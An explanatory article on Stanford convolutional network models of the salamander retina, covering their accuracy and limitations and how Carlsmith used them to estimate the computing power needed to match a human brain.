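# Convolutional network models of the retina as evidence about the computing power of the brain

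## Why would a model of the eye bear on forecasts of AI?

The retina is the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye that converts light into electrical signals for the brain. Between 2016 and 2023 a group at Stanford University built small convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a type of artificial neural network best known from image recognition, that predict how a salamander's retina responds to natural scenes. The group built them to study the eye, but one was also used in an estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain.

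Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, made that estimate at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) assumed that a powerful enough computer could in principle perform any cognitive task a brain can, and tried to estimate how powerful it would need to be. Earlier forecasters had looked for the date when computer hardware would equal the brain. Carlsmith accepted the objection that hardware also needs the right software, which may be very hard to create. His figures were instead inputs to a colleague's study of what it would cost to train advanced AI systems.

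### Counting operations

Carlsmith measured computing power in floating point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition, multiplication or other arithmetic step on two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. In this report, 1e15 means a one followed by fifteen zeros. The V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performed up to about 1e14 FLOP/s.

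The measure leaves out how much data a machine can store and how fast it can move that data to where the arithmetic happens, and either can be the bottleneck. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich did not have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the connection strengths in his brain simulation, so he regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith set such problems aside by assuming enough memory and bandwidth (the rate at which data can move) to keep the arithmetic units busy.

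His figures also exclude training, the process of adjustment that gives a neural network its abilities. ResNet-152, an image classifier, uses about 1e10 FLOP to label one picture, but training it took about 1e19, a billion times as many. A computer that could run a program as capable as a brain might therefore be far too slow to train one.

### Four methods, and what "enough" means

Carlsmith used four methods to estimate how much computing power it would take to match the brain. The mechanistic method estimates the computation needed to model the brain's neurons and synapses (the junctions between neurons) in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. The functional method takes an artificial system that can already do the job of some part of the brain and scales up the computation it uses to the whole brain. The limit method calculates an upper bound from the brain's energy use and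 Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit of information. The communication method, which Carlsmith treated only briefly, starts from the rate at which the brain moves information.

Carlsmith put most weight on the mechanistic method. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), gives the core calculation. A brain has roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses. If each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, then between 1e13 and 1e15 signals cross synapses every second. Counting 1 FLOP for the effect of each signal, or 100 to leave room for complications, gives a range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Simple models of when a neuron fires, and various models of learning, fit in the same range.

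Taking everything together, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. He put the chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

These claims are about how much computing power would be enough. Carlsmith compares his position to that of someone who wants to bridge a river and has one old bridge to study. Counting its bricks shows how many would be enough, but a cleverer design might need far fewer. The 1e21 figure means that he is more than 90% confident that 1e21 FLOP/s would be enough, not that this much is required.

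The functional method is appealing because a mechanistic estimate can be badly wrong if it counts the wrong parts. Carlsmith illustrates this with the V100, a chip whose computing power is known. An engineer who had no idea how the chip works might count its transistors, about 2e10, and allow one FLOP for each of them per clock cycle, at about 1e9 cycles per second. That gives 2e19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times what the chip can actually do. A functional estimate avoids this mistake by starting from the job and using an artificial system that does it. If that system is wasteful, the estimate will be too high, but it can still support a claim about how much computing power is enough. If the system does only part of the job, the estimate may be too low, and then it does not establish sufficiency. A functional estimate therefore needs a part of the brain whose job someone can state in full.

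### The retina as a test case

The retina is the usual candidate. In a human eye, light falls on about 100 million photoreceptors, made up of rods for dim light and cones for daylight. Their output varies smoothly with the light, whereas most neurons signal over a distance with brief electrical pulses called spikes. This output passes to interneurons, the cells in the middle of the circuit. Bipolar cells carry the signal forward, while horizontal and amacrine cells connect the circuit sideways, largely by inhibiting their neighbours. The last cells in the circuit are the ganglion cells. *Variability in Retinal Neuron Populations and Associated Variations in Mass Transport Systems* (Zouache, 2022) puts their number at about one million. Their long fibres form the optic nerve, and the brain receives the eye's output as the pattern of spikes in those fibres.

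Each ganglion cell has a receptive field, which is the region of the image and the pattern within it that the cell responds to. Roska and Meister (2014), in *The Retina Dissects the Visual Scene into Distinct Features*, count about 20 types of ganglion cell. Each type covers the entire retina, so the brain gets about 20 differently processed versions of the scene.

The retina is convenient to study for several reasons. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019), Meister, a neuroscientist at the California Institute of Technology, called it probably the best understood part of the brain. An experimenter controls its input completely, by choosing what to show it, and knows that the spikes in the optic nerve are the output that matters. In deeper areas such as the hippocampus, a researcher can record spikes without knowing which of their features are essential.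 Information in the retina also flows almost entirely one way, from the photoreceptors to the optic nerve, with little coming back from the brain. The tissue also survives outside the animal; according to the review *What the salamander eye has been telling the vision scientist's brain*, isolated salamander retina keeps responding to light long enough for an electrode array to record many ganglion cells at once.

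After thirty years of effort, people with retinal implants remain functionally blind, which might seem to count against this argument. Meister answered that the obstacle is getting the signals to the nerve rather than computing them. Engineers could work out suitable spike trains, but they cannot deliver them to the right nerve fibres one at a time.

The retina turns light into neural signals and does the first stage of visual processing, but it is less clear whether anyone can state its job in full. Gollisch and Meister (2010), in *Eye Smarter than Scientists Believed*, raised the possibility that "we haven't yet understood what the retina is for". In the textbook account, the retina adjusts for brightness and sharpens the image. The horseshoe crab does both within its photoreceptor layer, and Gollisch and Meister thought these tasks far too modest for a circuit with at least 50 types of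 cell.

### Moravec's estimate

The best-known functional estimate uses something close to the textbook account. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, repeated a calculation that he had first published ten years earlier. He assumed that each of the million ganglion cells reports on one patch of the image, and that what it reports is an edge or a movement, a difference in light across space or over time. From his work on robot vision he knew that a program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement in a comparable video image. He took the retina to process about ten images a second. Hence:

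1e6 ganglion cells × 100 calculations × 10 times per second = 1e9 calculations per second

That comes to 1,000 calculations per second for each ganglion cell. Moravec counted instructions, which are not quite the same unit as FLOP. The factor of 100 has some support from Barak Pearlmutter, an expert whom Carlsmith consulted, who expected Moravec's robot vision figures to be accurate. The factor of ten is less well supported. Ten frames a second is roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate images, but Moravec acknowledged that they can still detect flicker up to about 50 flashes a second.

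The larger doubt concerns the job description, because retinas do a good deal besides detecting edges and motion. Gollisch and Meister describe several examples:

- **Anticipating motion.** A cone takes tens of milliseconds to reach its peak response, and in that time a well-served tennis ball travels about two metres. Activity among the ganglion cells ought to trail behind a moving object. Instead it keeps level with the object's true position, or even with its leading edge.
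- **Responding to an omitted flash.** If a regular series of flashes skips a beat, some ganglion cells fire at the moment when the missing flash was due.
- **Adapting to light.** Ambient light varies over about nine powers of ten in the course of a day, while a spiking neuron's output covers about two, so the retina has to keep resetting its sensitivity.
- **Suppressing vision during eye movements.** When the eye jumps from one point to another, the image sweeps across the retina too fast to be of use, and amacrine cells strongly inhibit many types of ganglion cell until it settles. Idrees, Baumann and colleagues (2022), in *Suppression without inhibition*, describe a further retinal contribution that does not rely on inhibition.

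The functions missing from Moravec's estimate don't necessarily each require much computation. Gollisch and Meister explain the anticipation of motion with fairly ordinary mechanisms. Receptive fields are wide enough for an approaching object to excite cells ahead of it, and a gain control turns down a cell's response once the object has arrived. Meister told Open Philanthropy that a model with three variables gets light adaptation about 80% right, and that the straight-through processing of the image would probably account for most of the computation needed for a whole functional retina. Moravec's figure is therefore incomplete, but not necessarily far too low.

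They do show a problem with estimating the retina's computation task by task, which is that nobody knows when the list of tasks is complete. The alternative, which the Stanford networks follow, is to model the ganglion cells' spikes directly. A model that reproduced those spikes for every scene would cover motion anticipation and every other task on the list, as well as any that researchers have yet to discover. It might also reproduce detail the brain doesn't use, and so need more computation than the tasks require.

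### A filter sliding over an image

A convolutional network receives an image as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, and moves a small filter across it. The filter is a grid of numbers too, its weights. At each position the network multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it, adds up the products, and writes the sum into a new grid. Take an image four pixels square, dark (0) on the left and bright (9) on the right, with a filter two pixels square:

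```
image          filter       output

0 0 9 9        -1  1        0 18 0
0 0 9 9        -1  1        0 18 0
0 0 9 9                     0 18 0
0 0 9 9
```

The sum is zero over the dark half. When the filter moves one step to the right, it straddles the boundary, and the sum is −0 + 9 − 0 + 9 = 18. After another step, both columns lie on bright pixels, and the sum is −9 + 9 − 9 + 9 = 0. The output is nonzero at the vertical edge and zero wherever the brightness is uniform.

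The filter's output then usually passes through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces every negative number with zero. An edge that ran from bright to dark would give −18 here, which this function would turn into zero, so detecting that edge would take a second filter. A filter and its grid of outputs make up a channel. Each layer of a network has several channels, and the filters in the next layer typically take input from all of them, which lets later layers detect combinations of features. Training sets the weights, starting from random values and adjusting them over many examples to reduce the gap between the network's output and the right answer. For a retina model, the right answer is the ganglion cells' actual response.

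The filter does four multiplications and three additions at each of the nine positions, so the whole pass takes 63 FLOP. On an image of 50 by 50 pixels, the same filter has 2,401 positions and takes 16,807 FLOP, still with only four weights. A convolutional network can therefore have few weights and still need a lot of computation, partly because of the image size chosen for its input.

This design might be expected to suit the eye because the retina's layout is much like that of a filter repeated at every position. Roska and Meister describe the retina as one local circuit per ganglion cell type, repeated across the whole surface. In the simplest ganglion cells, the circuit does little more than take a weighted average of the light over the receptive field. The match is looser in primates because their ganglion cells are packed more densely towards the fovea, the small central patch used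 for seeing fine detail, whereas a convolutional filter is identical everywhere.

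## How do the networks predict what the retina sends to the brain, and how well?

The Stanford networks take in a short stretch of greyscale video and predict each ganglion cell's current firing rate, in spikes per second. The group published two main versions. McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017) described the first in *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes*, which they had presented at the machine learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS) in December 2016. The group posted the second on bioRxiv, a site where biologists share papers before a journal accepts them, and kept revising it. Its title was *Deep learning models reveal internal structure and diverse computations in the retina* in June 2018 and *The dynamic neural code of the retina for natural scenes* by December 2019. Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023) published the final paper in the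 journal *Neuron* in September 2023, as *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*.

Carlsmith cited "Maheswaranathan et al. (2019)", most likely the December 2019 preprint, judging by the date. He took the network's dimensions from Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020*, an interview with the paper's senior author. Those dimensions exactly match the network in the *Neuron* paper, so that paper documents the network whose computing requirements Carlsmith used. This network has three layers, like the 2016 network, but its second layer has 8 channels instead of 16.

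### The recordings

The experimenters took retinas from larval tiger salamanders and recorded the ganglion cells' spikes with an array of 60 electrodes while a video monitor projected images onto the tissue. The images were greyscale photographs of natural scenes, reduced to a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Each square was 50 micrometres wide on the retina, so the picture was 2.5 millimetres across.

An eye is never completely still, so the experimenters moved each photograph at random, by roughly half a square per frame at 30 frames per second. Once a second they switched to another part of the photograph or to a different photograph, to imitate the way an eye jumps between points. For comparison they also showed white noise, a grid in which each square is black or white at random. The main text of the *Neuron* paper gives the length of the sequence as 50 minutes, but the methods section gives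 54 minutes for training the network and another 6 for checking it during training.

For the final test, the experimenters showed a different minute of video five to ten times. A ganglion cell does not respond identically each time, so they averaged its firing rate over the repeats and compared the network's prediction with that average. They also used the repeats to measure the retina's reliability, by calculating the correlation between a cell's average response over one block of trials and its average over another. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two averages rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 that they have no linear relationship.

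The published results cover 26 cells from three retinas, which contributed 5, 4 and 17 cells. All but one were OFF cells, which respond when the light dims, although 17 of these also respond when it brightens. The group left out any cell with a reliability of 0.3 or less, including a few ON cells, which respond to brightening. Baccus told Open Philanthropy that his lab does not specially select the cells it tests, and that he would expect similar success with any set of them. But the reliability threshold is itself a form of selection, and it may have excluded many cells. Dobek, Jankowski and Krawiec (2025), in *Modeling Retinal Ganglion Cells with Neural Differential Equations*, used the Stanford group's public data and counted 9, 14 and 27 cells in the three sessions. If these are the same recordings, the threshold removed 24 of 50 cells. A model cannot be fairly scored against a cell whose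 responses to the same stimulus vary too much, but the accuracy figures may then describe only about half of the cells recorded.

### Inside the network

The network divides time into steps of 10 milliseconds. To predict the firing rate at one step, it uses the last 40 steps (400 milliseconds) of video.

| Layer | Channels | What each filter covers | Positions in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 15 × 15 squares (750 micrometres across), over all 40 time steps | 36 × 36 |
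| 2 | 8 | 11 × 11 positions (550 micrometres across), in all 8 channels of layer 1 | 26 × 26 |
| 3 | one output per ganglion cell | all 26 × 26 positions, in all 8 channels of layer 2 | none: a single firing rate |

Each filter in the first layer has 15 × 15 × 40 = 9,000 weights. It covers time as well as space, so it can detect a change, such as a spot that was bright a fifth of a second ago and has since gone dark. The network applies the filter at 36 positions along each side of the image and sets negative results to zero. The second layer processes the first layer's output in the same way, but its filters have no time dimension. In the third layer, each ganglion cell has its own 5,408 weights, one for every position in every channel of the second layer, and a smoothed version of the same threshold keeps the cell's firing rate from going below zero.

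The network's three thresholds roughly match three strong thresholds in the eye, at the output of the bipolar cells, at the output of the amacrine cells, and where the ganglion cell produces spikes. McIntosh and colleagues found that accuracy improved with each added layer up to three and then levelled off. The review *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) similarly concludes that two layers are often enough for still images flashed briefly at the retina, but that natural scenes that change over time seem to need at least three.

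Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded spikes as probable as possible, given the predicted firing rates. It took about eight hours on one graphics chip. During training, the group built each large filter from a chain of filters three squares wide, which reduced the count of numbers to adjust in the first layer from 72,000 to 6,336. They then merged each chain into a single filter. They trained one network per retina for each kind of stimulus, so all the cells recorded in a retina share the first two layers and differ only in the third.

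The networks predict a firing rate, but the brain receives spikes. Baccus considered this a minor problem, since a program can generate random spikes at the predicted rate. Real ganglion cells, however, vary less than these random spikes when they fire fast. McIntosh and colleagues came closer to the real pattern by adding random noise inside the network during training. The variability of the network's output then grew with its firing rate in roughly the way the retina's does.

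### How accurate are the predictions?

The older standard is the linear-nonlinear (LN) model, which applies one filter to the image and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. A generalized linear model (GLM) adds the effect of the cell's own recent spikes. Both can do well on simple stimuli, but a single filter misses fine detail. If narrow black and white stripes inside a cell's receptive field swap places, the total light stays the same, so the output of a filter that only adds up the light doesn't change, but many real ganglion cells fire at every swap.

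The convolutional networks predicted responses to natural scenes and white noise substantially better than either older model. They also needed less data. In the 2016 study, a network trained on 25 minutes of recording did better than an LN model fitted to all 60 minutes, even though the network had about 150,000 adjustable numbers and the LN model about 4,000. When McIntosh and colleagues fitted all three kinds of model to white noise and tested them on natural scenes, the network again did best.

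Two reviewers, whose comments NIPS (2016) published with the paper, thought the comparison unfair. One objected that the GLM lacked connections between neighbouring cells, which had been central to the accuracy of the original version. The other saw "major problems" in how the group had set up the LN models. The GLM in the 2023 paper still has no such connections, so the size of the network's lead remains open to dispute. For estimating how much computing power the brain needs, that lead matters less than how closely the network matches the retina.

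Carlsmith reported a correlation above 0.7 between the network's predictions and the retina's responses, against a retinal reliability of 0.8. This agrees with Baccus, who put the network's correlation at about 85–90% of the retina's own. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in a response that a prediction accounts for. By this simple method, the network accounts for 49% of the variation and the retina's own repeated responses for 64%, so the network explains about 77% of the explainable variation.

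That figure is probably too generous. The reliability is a correlation between two noisy averages, whereas a perfect model would have no noise. If the noise in the two averages is independent, such a model would score the square root of 0.8, or about 0.89. Against that ceiling, a correlation of 0.7 accounts for about 61% of the explainable variation. Maheswaranathan and colleagues acknowledge that more repeats would raise the limit, so their claim of accuracy "nearing experimental limits" applies to an experiment with five to ten repeats.

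Other laboratories have since tested the networks on the public data, with mixed results. Azeglio, Calbiague Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Higher-Order Convolution Improves Neural Predictivity in the Retina*, obtained a correlation of 0.61 for the 2016 design and 0.72 for the later one, with reliability again at 0.80. They then changed the first layer so that it could multiply pairs of inputs as well as add them, and reached 0.75. Some of the gap between 0.72 and 0.80 was therefore due to the model rather than to noise in the recordings.

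Dobek and colleagues had more trouble. Their first reconstruction was less accurate than the published model, partly because the *Neuron* paper left out some details of the design. After they changed the measure of error used in training, they reached 0.57 to 0.59. They considered this very close to the published results, but it is well below 0.7. The difference may come from the choice of cells, since they seem to have scored every cell in the public recordings, including those the Stanford group would have left out as unreliable. They also noticed that the network often predicted the timing of a burst correctly but gave far too high a firing rate. This kind of error does not lower the correlation if the prediction is too high by the same factor throughout.

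### Does the network work like a retina?

Maheswaranathan and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the networks work at least partly as the retina does. If a network matched the retina's output on one kind of video but worked in a completely different way, there would be little reason to trust it on anything else.

The group compared the network's internal signals with recordings from interneurons, although they had trained it only on ganglion cells. The recordings came from 43 bipolar and amacrine cells in other retinas, made with fine electrodes while the tissue was exposed to white noise. The group gave the network the same white noise and searched every position in its 16 channels for the signal that best followed each cell. Every cell had a close match, confined to one small area of the image. These matches were about as good as the best matches between one recorded interneuron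 and another. Searching so many candidates favours the network somewhat, but the comparison between real cells also used best matches.

The resemblance between the network and the retina has limits. The recorded interneurons were mostly OFF cells, and the authors do not claim that each layer of the network corresponds to one class of cell. Bipolar cells in the eye connect directly to ganglion cells, whereas all signals in the network pass through the second layer. A network channel can also excite some targets and inhibit others, which retinal cells seldom do.

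The other evidence comes from repeating classic experiments on the networks. The group trained them only on jittered photographs, then showed them flashes, gratings and moving bars. The networks anticipated the position of a moving bar and responded to an omitted flash, two of the abilities missing from Moravec's estimate. When a bar reversed direction, they produced the burst of simultaneous firing that real ganglion cells produce. They responded sooner to stronger flashes, and became faster and less sensitive when contrast was high. They fired at both swaps in each cycle of a reversing grating, and some model cells switched briefly from responding more to dark to responding more to light.

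This is stronger evidence than a high correlation on more video of the same kind, because the photographs contained no objects moving on their own and no regular flashes. It is also less exact, because for the moving bars and the omitted flash, the group compared the network with other researchers' published recordings. The results therefore show the right type of behaviour but not a match to particular cells. The training material mattered a good deal, since networks trained on white noise did not respond to the omitted flash at all and adapted much less to contrast.

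The networks trained on photographs failed to reproduce the behavior of some ganglion cells, which fire when an object moves differently from its background but not when the whole scene moves together, as it does when the eye moves. The group suspected the training material, since everything in a jittered photograph moves together. They recorded the retina's responses to films of fish swimming in an aquarium and trained new networks on those recordings. The new networks did distinguish the two kinds of motion, and the group concluded that "if a stimulus does not engage a computation, the model cannot capture it". The abstract of the 2018 preprint, however, had listed sensitivity to object motion among the successes of networks fitted only to natural scenes.

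The fix is encouraging for Carlsmith's purposes because the group changed the training videos and, as far as the paper reports, did not enlarge the network. But they ran the other seven tests on networks trained on photographs, so the eight successes do not all come from one network. The episode also makes it hard to know what else the networks lack, because a missing ability can go unnoticed until someone thinks to test for it.

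### What the networks leave out

The network has a memory of 400 milliseconds, so it cannot reproduce slower forms of adaptation, which last for seconds or tens of seconds. McIntosh and colleagues added a recurrent layer, which feeds its earlier activity back into itself, with a memory of ten seconds. The extended network adapted over a few seconds when the contrast changed. By 2023 the group had also begun to add simplified versions of the slow synaptic processes thought to cause this adaptation.

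Other omissions come from the experiments. The video was greyscale, and its average brightness was constant. As of January 2020, Baccus's laboratory had not really tested dim light or rapid changes between bright and dim, although the retina works in both daylight and starlight. Baccus did not expect this to be a serious obstacle. The chemistry by which photoreceptors adjust to the light level is complicated, but he thought software could imitate its effect fairly easily.

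Baccus's laboratory had also not checked whether the network reproduces correlations between cells. Two ganglion cells may fire together more often than their separate firing rates would predict, and the brain may use that information. A model can predict each cell well and still get the correlations wrong. According to Baccus, some researchers think matching individual cells is enough, but most think the correlations matter.

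Another Stanford neuroscientist, E.J. Chichilnisky, who is developing an artificial retina, told Carlsmith that mouse retinas are very different from human ones, that monkey retinas differ from one another, and that individual people's may too (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky, January 23, 2020*). He was also less optimistic than Baccus about the state of the field. Baccus thought that full models of the retina's response to natural scenes were in sight, and that scaled-up versions of his small networks would probably be adequate. Chichilnisky believed that an adequate model was possible, but said that "we are not that close" to reproducing the retina's code. His laboratory had recorded from about 500,000 ganglion cells, and he was not sure that even this was enough to cover the range of things an eye might see.

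Work on other species has narrowed this gap. Carlsmith's second example of a retina model, a recurrent network that Batty and colleagues (2017) trained on primate ganglion cells, captured around 80% of the explainable variation. Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues have since applied convolutional networks to primates (*Convolutional neural network models of the primate retina reveal adaptation to natural stimulus statistics*, 2024). Azeglio and colleagues tested both Stanford designs on mouse cells, using a checkerboard that they stretched, rotated and tilted. The 2016 design reached a correlation of 0.58, or 0.66 with their modified first layer. The approach clearly works outside the salamander, although the mouse test used only the 40 most reliable cells in the recording and a distorted checkerboard rather than natural scenes.

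Baccus raised a more basic problem with scoring models by correlation, which treats every part of the signal as equally important. Missing a tiger hidden in the bushes would be a serious mistake, but it might lower a model's score only slightly. He thought a model would avoid this problem if it matched each cell as well as the cell matches itself across repeated trials, and also captured the correlations between cells. Such a model would reproduce everything the retina sends to the brain "almost by definition".

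The group's own results support his view. The recurrent network of 2016 could adapt over several seconds, but it predicted responses to natural scenes only about as well as the network without recurrence. The later network's predictions for jittered photographs came close to the retina's own reliability, but the network could not distinguish a moving object from a moving eye.

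## How much computation would a whole retina take on these models?

Baccus and his colleagues worked out what their own network costs to run, and Open Philanthropy published the calculation in its notes of the interview. The network makes a new prediction every 10 milliseconds. For one ganglion cell, that takes:

```
Layer 1   (40 × 15 × 15 × 2 + 1) × 36 × 36 × 8   =  1.87e8 FLOP
Layer 2   (8 × 11 × 11 × 2 + 1) × 26 × 26 × 8    =  1.05e7 FLOP
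Layer 3   8 × 26 × 26 × 2                        =  10,816 FLOP

Total                                            =  1.97e8 FLOP per step
× 100 steps per second                           ≈  2e10 FLOP/s
```

In the first line, each of a filter's 9,000 weights (40 × 15 × 15) requires two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and the threshold requires one more. The network repeats this at 36 × 36 positions in each of 8 channels. Some engineers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which would roughly halve every figure here.

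The first layer does almost 95% of the work, and all the ganglion cells in a patch of retina share it. An extra cell adds only 10,816 FLOP per step, so the cost per cell depends mainly on how many cells the network serves:

| Ganglion cells served | Whole network (FLOP/s) | Per cell (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.97e10 | 2e10 |
| 5 to 15, as in a typical experiment | 1.97e10 | about 2e9 |
| 676, one per position in the second layer's output | 2.04e10 | 3e7 |
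| 2,500, one per square of the image | 2.24e10 | 1e7 |

The computation per cell falls about two-thousandfold from the first row to the last, although the network's total computation is almost the same in each. Nobody had trained the network on 676 or 2,500 cells. Baccus said only that he could easily imagine scaling up to those numbers.

### From one patch to a million ganglion cells

In the report on Coefficient Giving's website, Carlsmith used the last row. At 1e7 FLOP/s per cell, a million ganglion cells need 1e13 FLOP/s, a tenth of a V100 chip's peak. He admitted he had no clear idea how to choose the number of cells. If he had used the number of cells in a typical experiment, the result would have been 2e15 FLOP/s.

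His choice can be checked against the density of cells in the eye, though neither he nor Baccus did so. Carlsmith quotes an area of 2,500 square millimetres for the human retina, which is on the high side. A million ganglion cells spread over that area would average 400 per square millimetre. At that density, the 6.25 square millimetres covered by the image in the salamander experiments would hold 2,500 cells. His choice is therefore reasonable for an average patch of human retina, but not for the region around the fovea, where cells are more crowded.

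Dividing by cells is still an awkward way to scale up, because most of the cost comes from positions in the image. The following arithmetic is again neither Carlsmith's nor Baccus's. Away from the edges of the image, each position costs about 1.6e7 FLOP/s in the first two layers, and each ganglion cell adds about 1.1e6 in the third:

whole retina ≈ 1.6e7 × positions + 1.1e6 × ganglion cells

Squares 50 micrometres wide, as in the experiments, would divide 2,500 square millimetres into a million positions. With a million ganglion cells, the total is about 1.7e13 FLOP/s. This is higher than Carlsmith's figure because the small network skips positions near the edges, where a filter would extend past the image, so its first layer covers 1,296 positions instead of 2,500. In a whole retina, a much smaller share of positions is near an edge.

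Human vision is much sharper than 50-micrometre squares would allow, at least near the fovea. Baccus told Open Philanthropy that in bright light the retina has about 5 million inputs, one for each cone. One position per cone would raise the total to about 8e13 FLOP/s. That is probably too high, because a network with 16 channels would then have 80 million units, while Baccus put the number of retinal cells other than photoreceptors at around 10 million. He thought a whole-retina model might need about one unit per cell, or perhaps one for every two or three interneurons. The version with a million positions has 16 million units, which is much closer to his estimate.

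### The recurrent network

Carlsmith's second retina model was a recurrent network. In *Multilayer Recurrent Network Models of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses*, Batty, Merel and colleagues (2017) trained such networks on parasol cells, one of the main types of ganglion cell in primates. The networks predicted responses to natural images better than generalized linear models and needed surprisingly little training data.

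By Carlsmith's account, the network has two layers of 50 units. Each unit in the first layer receives a patch of 31 by 31 pixels and the previous activity of its own layer. Each unit in the second receives the output of the first layer and, again, the previous activity of its own. The cost is:

```
Layer 1   (31 × 31 + 50) × 50   =  50,550 multiply-adds
Layer 2   (50 + 50) × 50        =   5,000 multiply-adds

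Total     55,550 × 2            ≈  1.1e5 FLOP per step
One step every 0.83 ms          ≈  1.3e8 FLOP/s
```

Carlsmith calculated 48,050 for the first layer because he left the recurrent inputs out of the multiplication, but the error does not change his rounded total. He used 1e5 FLOP per step and 1e8 FLOP/s per ganglion cell, or 1e14 FLOP/s for a million cells.

This is ten times his figure for the convolutional network, but he calculated the two differently. He divided the convolutional network's computation among 2,500 cells, but assigned all of the recurrent network's computation to one cell because he was unsure how it would scale. Batty and colleagues' networks share features across cells. If the cells share only the weights, and each has its own patch of image, the network must run once for every cell and 1e8 is right. If ten cells can use the results of a single run, the computation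 per cell falls to about 1e7.

The length of the time step matters just as much. The recurrent network updates about 1,200 times a second, and the convolutional network updates 100 times. At 100 updates a second, the recurrent network would need about 1.1e7 FLOP/s even if it modeled only one cell, which is almost exactly Carlsmith's figure for the convolutional network. The gap between 1e13 and 1e14 is therefore weak evidence that a primate's retina takes more computation than a salamander's.

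### The same predictions with less arithmetic

The figure of 2e10 FLOP/s assumes that the convolutional network runs with its large filters. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained each large filter as a chain of small ones, then merged the chain. Merging does not change the predictions, because the small filters only multiply and add, but it considerably increases the amount of arithmetic.

The methods section gives enough detail to work out how much computation the unmerged version needs. In the first layer, the first link covers 3 × 3 squares over all 40 time steps, and each of the six other links covers 3 × 3 positions in all 8 channels. Together they take about 2.5e7 FLOP per step, compared with 1.87e8 for the merged layer. The second layer's chain of five links takes 5.2e6 instead of 1.05e7. The whole network then needs about 3e9 FLOP/s, less than a sixth of the published figure, and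 makes identical predictions. For a retina with a million positions and a million ganglion cells, the total falls from 1.7e13 to about 3e12 FLOP/s.

Separating space from time in the first layer would be another way to reduce the computation. Each filter would consist of one spatial pattern, 15 × 15 squares, and one time course of 40 steps. At each step the network would apply the pattern to the newest frame, store the result, and then apply the time course to the last 40 stored results. Each filter would then take 225 + 40 = 265 multiply-adds at each position instead of 9,000. The network's total would fall about twelvefold, to 1.6e9 FLOP/s. The reduction for a whole retina would be smaller, because the second and third layers would make up more of the computation, and the total would again be about 3e12 FLOP/s.

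Unlike the chain, this change could make the predictions worse. The published filters do not separate space from time. The first link in the chain has its own weights for every combination of square and time step. A single pattern with a single time course cannot represent a filter whose centre and surround respond at different speeds. Two patterns, each with its own time course, could represent such a filter using 530 multiply-adds, still a seventeenth of the original number. Only retraining the network would show how much accuracy it lost. Separating space from time is familiar in retina modelling, and Batty and colleagues built a hybrid model with separate spatial and temporal parts.

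### How small could a retina model be?

A network fitted to recordings shows that a certain amount of computation is enough to reach a certain accuracy on the stimuli tested. Less computation might also be enough, because the researchers may not have looked for, or found, the network that needs the least. Other stimuli might require more. McIntosh and colleagues found that predicting responses to natural scenes takes a richer set of channels than predicting responses to white noise. Vystrčilová and colleagues found that models of primate retinas trained on either white noise or natural movies could not accurately predict responses to the other.

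Maheswaranathan and colleagues tried to keep the number of channels small. They varied it in the first two layers and chose eight per layer, the smallest number that came close to the best accuracy. Eight is also about the number of groups into which they had earlier sorted salamander amacrine cells by response timing. But they chose the filter sizes, which affect the amount of computation more, by how well the network predicted held-out data. The filters are much larger than those used in image recognition, which are usually at most five squares across.

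A single ability can take much less computation. The group traced how much each first-layer channel contributed to the network's output, using a method that Hidenori Tanaka and colleagues, several of them from the same group, had applied to retina models in 2019. Three channels mattered for the response to an omitted flash, two that respond to dimming and one that responds to brightening. The group then built a reduced model that adds together the outputs of only those three channels and passes the sum through a threshold. It has no second convolutional layer, yet it reproduced the main features of the response, including the way its timing shifts with the rhythm of the flashes. However, such a model explains only one phenomenon, and the retina has to produce all of them with the same cells. How much computation a complete model needs depends on how far different abilities can share channels.

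Dobek and colleagues offer more ambiguous evidence. They replaced the final part of the network with units governed by differential equations, which left the models with between a fifth and an eighth as many adjustable numbers. Their best version had a smaller average error in firing rate than the convolutional network, but a lower correlation (0.48 to 0.57, against 0.57 to 0.59) because it was worse at timing the bursts. The number of adjustable numbers is also a poor guide to how much computation the models need, since a convolutional network uses the same weights at many positions.

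A more faithful model may need to be larger. Maheswaranathan and colleagues expect that a network would need more than eight channels per layer if each channel could only excite or only inhibit, as most retinal cells do. With 16 channels per layer, the computation at a million positions would roughly double, to 3.7e13 FLOP/s. Some retinal cells also produce spikes in their dendrites, the branches that receive signals. Baccus told Open Philanthropy that capturing this might take five layers instead of three, although his laboratory had seen no benefit from adding layers. Two more layers like the second would add only about a fifth to the total, so neither change comes close to adding another factor of ten.

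### Why Carlsmith suspected an overcount

Carlsmith thought the models might use too little computation, because reproducing a retina's output accurately for every stimulus might take more. But he also thought it plausible that they use more than the retina's job requires, possibly much more. The amount they use depends on choices such as input size and architecture that nobody had shown to be necessary, and in 2020 attempts to predict retinal spikes with deep networks were at an early stage. More efficient ways of running the same network support this second view, since they reduce the computation by at least a factor of six.

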